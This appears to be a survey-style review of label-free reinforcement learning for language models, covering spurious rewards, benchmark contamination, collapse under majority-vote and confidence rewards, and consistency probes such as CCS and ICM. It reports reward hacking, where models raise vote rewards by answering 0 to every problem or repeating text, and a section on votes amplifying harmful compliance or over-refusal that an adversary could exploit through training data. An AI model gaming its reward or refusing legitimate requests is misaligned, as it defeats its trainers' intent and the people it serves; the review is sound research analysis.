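A model may score higher after label-free training for reasons other than the reward. Reinforcement learning also adapts a model to the prompt format and strengthens behaviors it already has. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much improvement remains when the reward is uninformative or wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which many label-free studies use, with GRPO and five different rewards. The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

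| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | The most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Majority-vote rewards beat wrong-label rewards by only three points, so most of their gain can't come from the votes being right. But Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong-label rewards, and some got worse.

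Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that coin flips can't reveal which answers are right. Let *R* be the reward, *C* the correctness of the answer, *X* the prompt and *H* the training history. The mutual information between reward and correctness is then zero:

$$I(R;\, C \mid H, X) = 0$$

If the reward does not depend on the answer key, replacing the key with a different one would not change the training run, so any gain must come from the model, the prompts or the algorithm.

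### Clipping and existing habits

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and a rule called clipping limits how far they move the policy. For each token, the algorithm compares the new probability with the old one:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

When *w* is above 1 + ε, a positive advantage no longer raises the token's probability, but a negative advantage can still lower it. When *w* is below 1 − ε, only a positive advantage changes the probability. Between the two limits, random rewards raise the probability as often as they lower it, so the changes cancel on average.

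*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ε = 0.2. A token with an old probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and updates push it back if it crosses either one. A token with an old probability of 0.85 has limits at 0.68 and 1.02. Its probability can never reach 1.02, so only the lower limit has an effect, which is to push the probability up. Random rewards can therefore make likely tokens even more likely.

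Shao and colleagues argue that training with random rewards strengthens useful habits from pretraining. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6%. Making the original model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" also raised its accuracy, by 15 percentage points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so strengthening this habit helps only a model that reasons well in code.

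The use of code can't explain every gain. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-label reward still improved MATH-500 scores.

The evidence that clipping causes the change is also mixed. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain over 650 steps, but some runs still improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, bound the size of the clipping effect and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal. They find that clipping makes the policy more confident, but that greater confidence alone doesn't make it more accurate.

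### Leaked test problems

Random rewards could also bring out memorised answers. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct final answer for 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly. Qwen's pretraining data therefore very probably contained much of MATH-500.

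This explanation is compatible with clipping, and Wu and colleagues use both. If the model has memorised an answer, the answer's tokens already have high probabilities, and clipping raises them further.

To remove the leak, they generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. But besides being new, many of the problems had long decimal answers, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. Random rewards may have failed because the model's performance on this task was harder to improve by changing its habits.

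Mao and colleagues found gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic word problems, which suggests that leaked questions aren't the whole explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorised answers to particular layers of the model. However, it treats a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, which would also be true of a question the model had learned to solve.

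### A low starting score

Part of the gain may come from measuring the untrained model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make this criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the Shao paper, gives the disputed starting score as 64.3% instead of 49.4%. From 64.3%, random rewards add 6.5 points and gold labels add 14.2, so random rewards produce less than half of the gold-label gain instead of almost three quarters. This comparison is rough because the two starting scores come from different evaluations.

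The prompt can account for a difference of this size. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, which marks up a question as part of a conversation, sharply lowered the accuracy of the base models. These models had not been trained on conversations in that format. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it had without the template. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training.

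Published starting scores for the same model also vary widely. For the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, Shao and colleagues report 41.6%, while *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) reports 58.2%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, cites a training run that started at 4.8%. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is larger than any gain in the table above.

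### Random rewards as a probe of ability

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more because they write fewer wrong solutions that a coin flip could reward. But coin flips penalise correct solutions as often as they reward them, so this proposal better explains why a strong model avoids damage than why it improves. Chen and colleagues report gains for Llama and QwQ, another model from Alibaba. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards gave no consistent benefit and sometimes made performance worse.

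Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the solutions is enough to explain the gains. They took two saved versions, or checkpoints, of OLMo-2-7B. The earlier one came from the end of pretraining, and the later one had also received a little mid-training, a further stage with more carefully selected data. Both checkpoints trained on exactly the same solutions with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per combination. The average gains, in percentage points, were:

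| Checkpoint that wrote the solutions | Gain of the earlier checkpoint | Gain of the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later | 2.9 | 13.7 |

In each row, coin flips rewarded the same wrong solutions for both checkpoints, so the difference must come from the model being trained. Mao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can reveal abilities a model has but rarely uses, and they propose using random-reward training to measure those abilities.

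Early in pretraining, OLMo-2-7B gained less than one point from either gold labels or random rewards. By the end of pretraining, gold labels raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly after mid-training began, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points.

These abilities may be fairly superficial. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning. With random rewards, the best run's score on real test problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Since the training prompts contained no problems, the model may mainly have learned to follow the instruction more reliably. Mao and colleagues accept that training may only improve how the model chooses its words, although they count that as an ability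 too.

Results also varied widely between runs. The average gain of 26.8 points came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from an 11.8-point loss to this 26.8-point gain, and it exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. This variation may explain why Shao and colleagues saw little benefit for OLMo. It also makes the best run a misleading measure of a label-free method, because a developer needs gold labels to identify it.

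### When the starting model is too weak

Random rewards show that a capable model can improve without useful feedback. A weak model can fail even with a reward that helps larger ones. Roy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes with the same set-up. These are the percentages correct on MATH-500:

| Parameters | Untrained | Gold labels | Majority vote (TTRL) | Self-certainty (Intuitor) |
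|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 |

The smallest model often produced no correct solution to a problem early in training, so any majority answer had to be wrong. This wasn't clear from its starting MATH-500 score, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model started lower, at 3.8%, but gained about 50 points from voting. That model already solved 55.3% of the easier GSM8K problems, compared with 26.4% for the smallest model, so its low MATH-500 score probably reflects trouble with the answer format.

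Roy and colleagues found that self-certainty also failed on a larger model when they used a different test, GSM8K. Training with it lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 73.3% to 26.6%, although the model's MATH-500 score rose. There is therefore no single model size at which label-free training starts to work.

Easier training problems helped the smallest model. Roy and colleagues' own method, CuMa, starts with easy problems and skips those on which no two answers agree. It brought the smallest model to 32.8% on MATH-500, close to the result with gold labels. But CuMa needs a way to sort problems by difficulty, and it trains on extra problems written by another language model.

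Model families also differ in how well they tolerate bad rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

### Controls for a label-free result

A random-reward run shows how much a model gains from the prompts and the algorithm alone. Researchers should repeat it with several random seeds, because a single run could be far from the average. Majority voting beat random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though by less than six points. In a similar test of Gorbett and Shirazi's cross-model entropy, the best trained verifier did clearly better than one with random weights. For internal coherence maximization, the closest equivalent to a random-reward run is a prompt with randomly labelled examples, which recovered much of the gain from gold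 labels.

A format-only run rewards any readable answer. Majority voting should be compared with one because it also gives no reward to unreadable answers, so some of its gain could come from teaching the model the format. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority voting gained almost twice as much as the format reward, so format alone doesn't explain the whole gain. Roy and colleagues don't include a format-only run in their main comparison, which makes the 50-point gain of their 1.5-billion-parameter model hard to interpret. Researchers should also give the untrained model the best prompt they can find before they measure any gain.

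Results need to hold across several model families. When Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on ten models, it worked consistently on Qwen models but often gave no gain on the others. Zuo and colleagues got gains with Llama-3.1-8B, so TTRL's voting can work outside the Qwen family, but not dependably. CoVo came within a point of the score with gold labels on a Llama model, and internal coherence maximization worked on both Llama and Claude models.

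A benchmark newer than the model rules out memorised test answers. On AIME 2025, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for gold labels. The other rewards, including the majority vote, changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The contest has 30 problems, so even the largest of these gains is little more than one extra problem solved. Wu and colleagues found signs of memorisation in Qwen3 models as well, so the MATH-500 gains that Wilson and colleagues measured on Qwen3-4B-Base are weaker evidence. A new benchmark can't rule out gains from learning the answer format, so the format-only run is still necessary.

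The last control is a gold-label run with the same prompts, number of updates, tuning effort and stopping rule as the label-free run. Roy and colleagues' shared set-up partly meets this standard, and in it voting came within a point of gold labels on the two larger models. ConsistRM's comparison doesn't meet it, because only the label-free run received the bonus for similar critiques.

Matching the results of gold labels is also weak evidence for a reward signal when random rewards do nearly as well on the same test. On MATH-500, gold labels beat random rewards by only 7.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and majority voting beat random rewards by 5.7 points.

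## Collapse and amplification under continued training

Most encouraging results for label-free rewards come from fairly short runs. When training continues, the reward often keeps rising while accuracy falls, a failure called collapse.

A majority-vote reward allows collapse because the policy's own answers determine which answer is rewarded. The policy can increase its reward by solving more problems, but also by making its answers agree. A policy trained on gold labels controls only its answers, not the labels used to score them. Confidence rewards have the same weakness as voting because the policy's own probabilities both produce the text and score it.

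Rahman and colleagues found an especially clear case of collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems, using majority votes as the reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. All the rollouts gave the same answer, so each earned the full reward of 1.

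Suppose a policy solves each problem in six of eight attempts. The majority vote is always right, and the average reward is 0.75. If the policy answers 0 in all eight attempts at every problem, the average reward rises to 1. Gold labels would give the first policy an average reward of 0.75 and the second almost 0.

Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can maximize a voting reward by giving the same answer, such as 0, to every prompt. Solving every problem correctly every time also earns the maximum reward, but this is much more difficult to learn on hard problems. The shortcut may also spread quickly because it requires the same change on every problem. Updates towards answering 0 would add up within a batch, whereas voting errors that push the model in unrelated directions mostly cancel.

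### A rise followed by a fall

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the about 17,000 problems in DAPO, once with majority votes and once with gold labels. They tested both models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 solutions per problem. They also tracked how often the majority-vote reward matched the one gold labels would have given.

At first, voting matched or beat gold labels on all three contests. Later, the vote reward kept rising but matched the gold reward less and less often, and the contest scores fell.

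Shafayat and colleagues expect voting to help as long as the vote is more accurate than a single answer. If single answers are right 60% of the time and votes 70%, a policy that learns to follow its votes will improve. Once nearly all its answers to a problem agree, the policy can learn nothing more about that problem from the vote. The reward can still rise on problems where the answers disagree, but the vote is least reliable on those problems.

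He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent collapse under five label-free rewards. They varied the randomness of sampling, the mini-batch size, the number of rollouts and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Some settings considerably changed the timing of the decline, but nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data.

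He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable when training on such rewards continues for long enough. Their experiments support this for large training sets, although they did the tuning on one small model. Their sharpening theorem doesn't prove it, because the theorem assumes that the first majority answer to each problem stays the majority. Under that assumption, accuracy on the training problems should settle at the accuracy of the first votes. When a model ends up answering 0 to every problem, many of those majorities have changed, so the explanation must include how training on one problem affects the answers to others.

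The starting model also affects the timing. In another comparison, the vote rewards of Qwen2.5-1.5B matched the gold rewards almost never by step 200. For a model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked solutions, the match stayed above 80% throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version of it improved before collapsing later. (He and colleagues use these differences to measure how suitable a model is for reinforcement learning.)

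Rahman and colleagues tested this kind of preparation on Llama-3.2-3B. After they fine-tuned it on 43,500 worked solutions that included the reasoning, majority voting improved its mathematics scores. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not produce such gains. However, the preparation used external labels, because the researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers.

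### The earlier collapse on DAPO

In 2025, Shafayat and colleagues had already seen a similar rise and fall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps on DAPO and then fell, while a model trained with gold labels continued to improve slowly. The fall coincided with a sudden jump in the vote reward and in the model's divergence from its starting point. After 1,200 steps, the model gave the answer 1 to every problem, along with incoherent text. The vote compares only final answers, so the reward didn't depend on whether the rest made sense.

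The reward also included a penalty of 0.001 times the KL divergence from the starting model, so a rise of 0.5 in the vote reward could outweigh an increase of up to 500 in the divergence. A stronger penalty would discourage the shortcut more, but it would also limit useful learning.

The two groups' step counts aren't directly comparable. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, so their peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, between a third and just over half of one pass through DAPO. The most stable run by He and colleagues lasted about four passes, although it used a different model.

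The difficulty of the data also mattered. On the easier MATH dataset, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed only when Shafayat and colleagues trained it for more than two passes. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base remained stable on MATH but also collapsed on DAPO, so greater size alone did not prevent it.

### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

Different rewards offer different shortcuts. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five rewards for one pass through DAPO, after tuning the settings for each one separately:

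| Reward | How to raise it without better answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole rollout | Write fewer tokens | Answers became too short |
| Average log-probability per token | Add predictable text | Repetition |
| Low token entropy | Add predictable text | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | Concentrate the probabilities at every token | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | Give the same answer more often | Slow decline |

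He and colleagues suggest averaging over the tokens as a remedy for short answers, but the second reward in the table is already such an average, and it led to repetition. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8. If the policy adds 100 repeated tokens, each with probability 0.99, the average log-probability rises from −0.22 to −0.12, although the answer is no better.

Self-certainty and voting did best in this comparison, but one pass was too short to show their long-term results. The voting run with the most stable settings later collapsed. Rahman and colleagues got much worse results with self-certainty, which led to collapse in every setting they tried. On mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty but remained stable with majority votes. The results may differ partly because Rahman and colleagues used one standard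 set of training settings, while He and colleagues tuned the settings for each reward.

The runs by Rahman and colleagues also qualify an earlier result about Intuitor. Zhao and colleagues had found that self-certainty was easy to exploit when a frozen model computed it, but not when the current policy did. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, training collapsed even though the current policy computed the score.

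Researchers disagree about why growing confidence eventually harms reasoning. One earlier proposal is that the first gains come from learning the answer format, and that later training suppresses the uncertain transition words that help a model reason. He et al. object that the base models in their comparison were less certain than the fine-tuned ones but collapsed sooner. They argue that falling uncertainty is a consequence of sharpening and can't be used on its own to predict whether sharpening will help.

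### Very small training sets

Training on fewer problems can prevent the collapse, at least for a while. He and colleagues drew sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more led to reward hacking. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

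Training on a small enough test set gives the same protection. On the 40 problems of AMC 2023, the vote reward and the gold reward both rose and then levelled off. The model also improved on AIME 2024, which it wasn't trained on.

Shafayat and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the training signal. With 30 problems, the policy soon settles on one answer to each. All the rollouts for a problem then earn the same reward, so further training changes the model little. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still disagree, so training continues to reward a habit that produces agreement on every problem.

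He and colleagues propose instead that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice that. This difference fits their explanation, but it seems small compared with the difference between stable training and collapse. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that stops receiving updates also stops diverging from the starting model.

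The safe training set size probably depends on the model and the problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 919 older AIME problems for ten passes (about 575 steps) without a collapse. That set is much larger than the 512-problem set that caused trouble for the smaller model.

With a small training set, the policy can earn almost all of the available reward by settling on one answer per problem, perhaps before it learns a shortcut common to all the problems. The incentive to agree remains, and the 600-step runs are too short to show what much longer training would do. Using a small set for this protection also means learning from very few problems.

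### Early stopping, fixed labels and easier problems

Early stopping does not change the reward; it selects the checkpoint from the best point in training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with gold labels. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other test sets, so the small sample was enough to choose a good stopping point. The reward still favors agreement, so the collapse would follow if training continued.

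A developer without gold labels could watch for a sudden jump in the reward or in the divergence from the starting model. This check would work less well for a slow decline, because the vote reward also rises while the model is still improving.

If the labels come from votes taken once, before training, the policy can't change them, so answering 0 gets no reward unless the stored label is 0. In the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues described earlier, fixed labels also made training much more stable than fresh votes did. But fixed labels contain the original model's mistakes, which the policy can learn. They also don't improve if the model's votes do, which matters if fresh votes soon become a better guide to the gold update, as Wilson and colleagues measured.

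Another option is to keep the fresh votes but train on easier problems. Without using gold labels, Shafayat and colleagues selected the third of DAPO on which the original model's most common answer had the largest share of the votes. The model trained on this third for three passes without collapsing and became roughly as accurate as one trained on all of DAPO with gold labels. When they instead used gold labels to select the third that the original model solved most often, the vote reward rose quickly and levelled off at about 0.9, so the model had little more to gain from agreement. The researchers say the model could still collapse with more training.

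### Soft votes and penalties for disagreement

RESTRAIN, a method from Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, tries to make the vote less decisive. It has three parts:

1. **Soft votes.** Each answer in the group serves as a possible label, and more frequent answers get more weight.
2. **A penalty for low agreement.** If the most common answer has fewer than three votes out of 16, every rollout for that problem gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1. This makes all of them less likely.
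3. **Problem weights.** Problems on which the original model's answers agreed more have a larger effect on training. These weights stay fixed.

The soft vote uses a bell-shaped curve *g* to turn each answer's share of the rollouts, *f*, into a weight:

$$w_j = \frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_{l} g(f_l)}$$

If the curve peaks at full agreement with a standard deviation of 0.5, the earlier group, with five answers of 50 and three of 40, gives the label 50 a weight of about 0.62 and the label 40 a weight of about 0.38. The two labels pull in opposite directions, so the update still favours 50, but with only about a quarter of the strength of an ordinary vote. With a seven-to-one split, the update has about 64% of the strength of an ordinary vote. The weighting therefore reduces the damage from close votes, but a wrong answer given by a large majority still receives strong support.

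Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 DAPO problems. Ordinary majority voting improved the model at first but collapsed after about 50 steps, whereas RESTRAIN remained stable for the whole run. The table gives percentages correct. The first column averages four mathematics benchmarks, and the other two are science tests:

| Training | Mathematics | MMLU-STEM | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
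| None | 34.3 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Gold labels | 49.0 | 73.7 | 38.7 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 40.0 | 59.4 | 33.6 |
| Votes on easy problems | 40.4 | 60.5 | 34.9 |
| Fixed votes | 40.7 | 59.4 | 34.5 |
| RESTRAIN | 46.1 | 80.9 | 40.2 |
| RESTRAIN without soft votes | 33.0 | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| RESTRAIN without the low-agreement penalty | 40.8 | 56.4 | 33.0 |
| RESTRAIN without problem weights | 46.3 | 63.8 | 37.0 |

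Yu and colleagues emphasise that RESTRAIN nearly matched gold labels, averaging 51.0% across all six benchmarks compared with 51.4% for gold labels. The near match depends on the science tests, because RESTRAIN was about three points behind in mathematics, the subject of the training problems. The problem weights raised its MMLU-STEM score by 17 points without improving its mathematics scores, so this gain may have little to do with better mathematical reasoning. On a second model, OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, RESTRAIN averaged 35.8%, compared with 30.6% for majority voting and 39.6% for gold labels.

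Without soft votes, training soon collapsed and the model did slightly worse in mathematics than before training. Giving every answer the same weight, however rare it was, led to an even earlier collapse.

The low-agreement penalty was also important for accuracy, but it counters the shortcut only indirectly. It discourages scattered guesses, and a policy that always answers 0 never incurs it, so it adds to the incentive to agree. Soft votes don't remove this incentive either, because a unanimous group still earns the full reward. RESTRAIN therefore slows the process that leads to collapse, but the stable runs don't rule out collapse after longer training.

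The method is also sensitive to its settings. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers increased the penalty from 1 to 2 or 5, and when they applied it to groups with fewer than five or eight agreeing answers. They found the best values by comparing benchmark scores, which required gold labels.

### Reworded questions and slower teachers

Co-rewarding, called Co-Reward earlier, gives a solution a second point for matching the vote on a reworded version of the question. If a misleading phrase makes the model answer 50 to the original question and 40 to the reworded one, neither answer can earn both points.

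The second vote doesn't remove the incentive to give one answer to everything, since a policy that always writes 0 earns both points on every question. That policy is more consistent across wordings than one that solves the problems but sometimes misreads them.

Another version of Co-rewarding takes the votes from a teacher, a copy of the policy that changes more slowly, so the policy can't immediately change the votes by changing its own answers. If the policy starts writing 0 while the teacher still gives varied answers, the zeros earn little reward.

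But the teacher gradually follows the policy. If its parameters move 1% of the way towards the policy's at each step, the teacher covers half the distance to an unchanged policy in about 69 steps, or about 693 steps at 0.1% per step. A slow teacher therefore only delays the feedback between the policy and its votes. Removing it completely requires a teacher that never changes, which is the same as using fixed labels and carries the same risk of learning the original model's mistakes.

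### Refusals and harmful answers

Voting can also strengthen behaviour that has nothing to do with correctness. Khattar and colleagues (2026) studied test-time reinforcement learning on data that mixed mathematics problems with harmful requests. Training tended to strengthen the model's dominant response to the harmful requests, whether that was refusal or compliance. This amplification wasn't clear in every case, but mathematics scores fell regardless of which response had been dominant.

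The sharpening formula shows how a moderate difference between two models can grow. Suppose a program sorts responses into refusals and compliance, and each full round multiplies the odds of the winning type by 2.72. After one round, a model that refuses 70% of the time would refuse about 86% of the time. A model that refuses 40% of the time would drop to about 20%, because compliance wins its votes. The same reward rule would therefore make the first model safer and the second more dangerous.

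More refusals aren't always an improvement either, because a model that learns to refuse whenever a prompt resembles a harmful one may also reject legitimate requests. When a model is trained on a mixed dataset, the same parameters produce both refusals and mathematical solutions, so learning one response pattern more strongly could interfere with the other. This may be one reason mathematics scores fell in both cases.

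Africa and Mani's experiments with consistency training point to a similar danger, because some faults became stronger when a model learned to repeat its usual behaviour. Someone who can influence the unlabelled training data could exploit this amplification. Removing harmful requests from the data would reduce the risk, but the vote can't determine which requests are harmful.

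## Consistent labels for the wrong concept

Collapse usually develops over many training steps. A label-free method can also go wrong from the start, by finding labels that fit together well but describe something the trainer didn't want. The argument for expecting this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A consistency score rewards any set of labels that fits together.
2. Several different concepts can each produce such a set on the same data.
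3. A high score therefore doesn't show that the labels follow the intended concept.

An example from Wen and colleagues illustrates the first premise. One claim is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another is the reverse. A second pair makes the same comparison between writing correct code and hacking the tests that check it. Only one claim in each pair can be true. Labels that favour honesty and correct code obey this rule, but so do labels that favour lying and hacking, which consistently pick the more harmful option. Wen and colleagues rely on the pretrained model's understanding of "harmless" to prefer the right set.

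The first premise therefore needs qualifying. Mutual predictability is high only for labels that follow a pattern the model can recognise, which rules out most arbitrary label sets. Among the rest, it favours the most salient concept, meaning the one the model picks out most readily from examples.

Burns and colleagues based contrast-consistent search (CCS) on the expectation that few features inside a language model, other than truth, would be consistent in the way truth is. This conflicts with the second premise.

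### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the CCS loss itself can't support this expectation. The method trains a probe to give confident, opposite probabilities to the "yes" and "no" versions of each question. Let *h* be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every question *q*, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now define a probe by

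$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The two probabilities always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. For 20 questions there are 2<sup>20</sup> such rules, more than a million, and each has a probe with zero loss.

A second theorem, which covers imperfect probes, shows that any probe's answers can be made to match any other rule without changing the loss. The method is to subtract both of the probe's probabilities from 1 wherever its answer differs from the rule's. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, so the sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9 and is still 0.1 away from 1. The proof uses a corrected loss, because the original one slightly favours low probabilities.

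These theorems show that the unwanted probes exist, but not that training produces them. In practice, a probe is a linear function of the model's activations and may be unable to represent a given rule, but this restriction rules out little on a small training set. With 1,000 questions and activations of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe has enough adjustable weights to fit almost any labelling of the questions that uses both answers. Most such probes would fail on new questions, though. Which probe training produces depends on the prompt, the model and the optimiser, and Farquhar and colleagues see no theoretical reason why it should be the one that tracks truth.

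### When an opinion displaces the truth

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what the methods find in practice. Their main model was Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, and one task was to decide whether a film review was positive. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest.

CCS and two simpler methods that look for the main division in the activations classified the reviews well without the extra words. Adding the words reduced accuracy to 50%, which is chance. The simpler methods mostly separated reviews containing "banana" from those containing "shed". Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS from 50 random starting points, and many of these runs separated the two groups perfectly.

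Real datasets rarely contain such an artificial division, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated a randomly chosen verdict as hers. All three methods predicted Alice's verdict accurately but did poorly on the review itself. The praise for Alice makes her opinion a strong distraction. A model further trained to follow instructions gave an equally clear result only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

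Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probe may detect whether the same word appears in both Alice's verdict and the answer in the prompt, rather than represent Alice's opinion. Its labels would still be consistent, and just as useless for classifying reviews.

In a third experiment, the opinion was only implied. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She labelled them correctly except for texts about companies, which she mislabelled because she disliked capitalism. The prompt left out her answer for the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. The simpler methods usually gave the right answer.

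The wording of an ordinary prompt also matters. On TruthfulQA, accuracy improved when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoid common myths. This instruction helps specify what counts as a correct answer, which is one purpose of a label, although Farquhar and colleagues treat it as irrelevant on the grounds that it doesn't change what the model knows. A developer without gold labels can't tell which of several reasonable prompts works best.

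### Whether truth stands out to a capable model

Other consistent concepts would matter less if truth were the most salient one. A capable model needs accurate information to predict text well, so truth might stand out more as models improve. On TruthfulQA, internal coherence maximization (ICM) was moderately less accurate than gold labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about equally accurate with a 70-billion-parameter one. This is weak evidence because the logical rule used on this dataset leaked information from the gold labels.

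Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability answers Farquhar and colleagues' criticism because it requires more than simple logical consistency. Mutual predictability does rule out labels with no recognisable pattern. But if every prompt states Alice's opinion, labels that copy her opinion are also easy to predict from one another, so the score gives little protection against this distraction.

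Another reply, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so a developer could list them and identify the right one. They doubt the list would be short. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as superstitions. A more capable model should represent these beliefs better too, so the features that could be mistaken for truth may grow stronger along with the truth feature.

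The reply is most convincing for data with no other obvious concept that the labels could consistently follow. School mathematics problems may be like this, which would explain why label-free methods do so well on them. The reply is much less convincing for political statements, which a reader can sort consistently by accuracy or by party.

### Poems about the sun

The poem test described earlier is the extreme case, because the wanted concept, a mention of the sun, isn't salient at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the pairs of poems, and Llama 70B was instructed only to judge which poem was better. ICM did not beat random guessing, as Wen and colleagues expected, because they had designed the task to be impossible without labels.

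The rule about the sun is simple, and labels that follow it would be completely coherent. But labels based on rhythm or originality would be just as coherent, and the word "better" suggests those qualities much more strongly. If the poem with the better rhythm is the one that mentions the sun in half of the pairs, a perfect judge of rhythm scores 50% on this test.

The Alice experiments failed in a different way, because the model could classify film reviews well without the distraction. A clearer instruction would fix the poem test, but it might not fix a task in which a more salient concept displaces the one in the instruction.

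### Competing features in more realistic data

Canavan and colleagues tested this situation with a wider range of methods, including CCS, bootstrapping and a probe along the main direction of variation in the activations. They didn't test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model. Bootstrapping is the nearest substitute for ICM, since earlier work had found their labels about equally accurate.

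The first dataset came from GSM8K. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B saw a correct and an incorrect solution and had to identify the correct one. Canavan and colleagues then attached a distracting feature to one of the two solutions at random:

| Distracting feature | Effect on most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's stated answer agrees with the solution | Accuracy fell by over 10 points |
| The solution has unusual punctuation | Accuracy stayed within 5 points |
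| The solution is in the past or future tense | Accuracy stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it was the most salient. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately, so their main evidence that the opinion was the most salient is the size of the damage.

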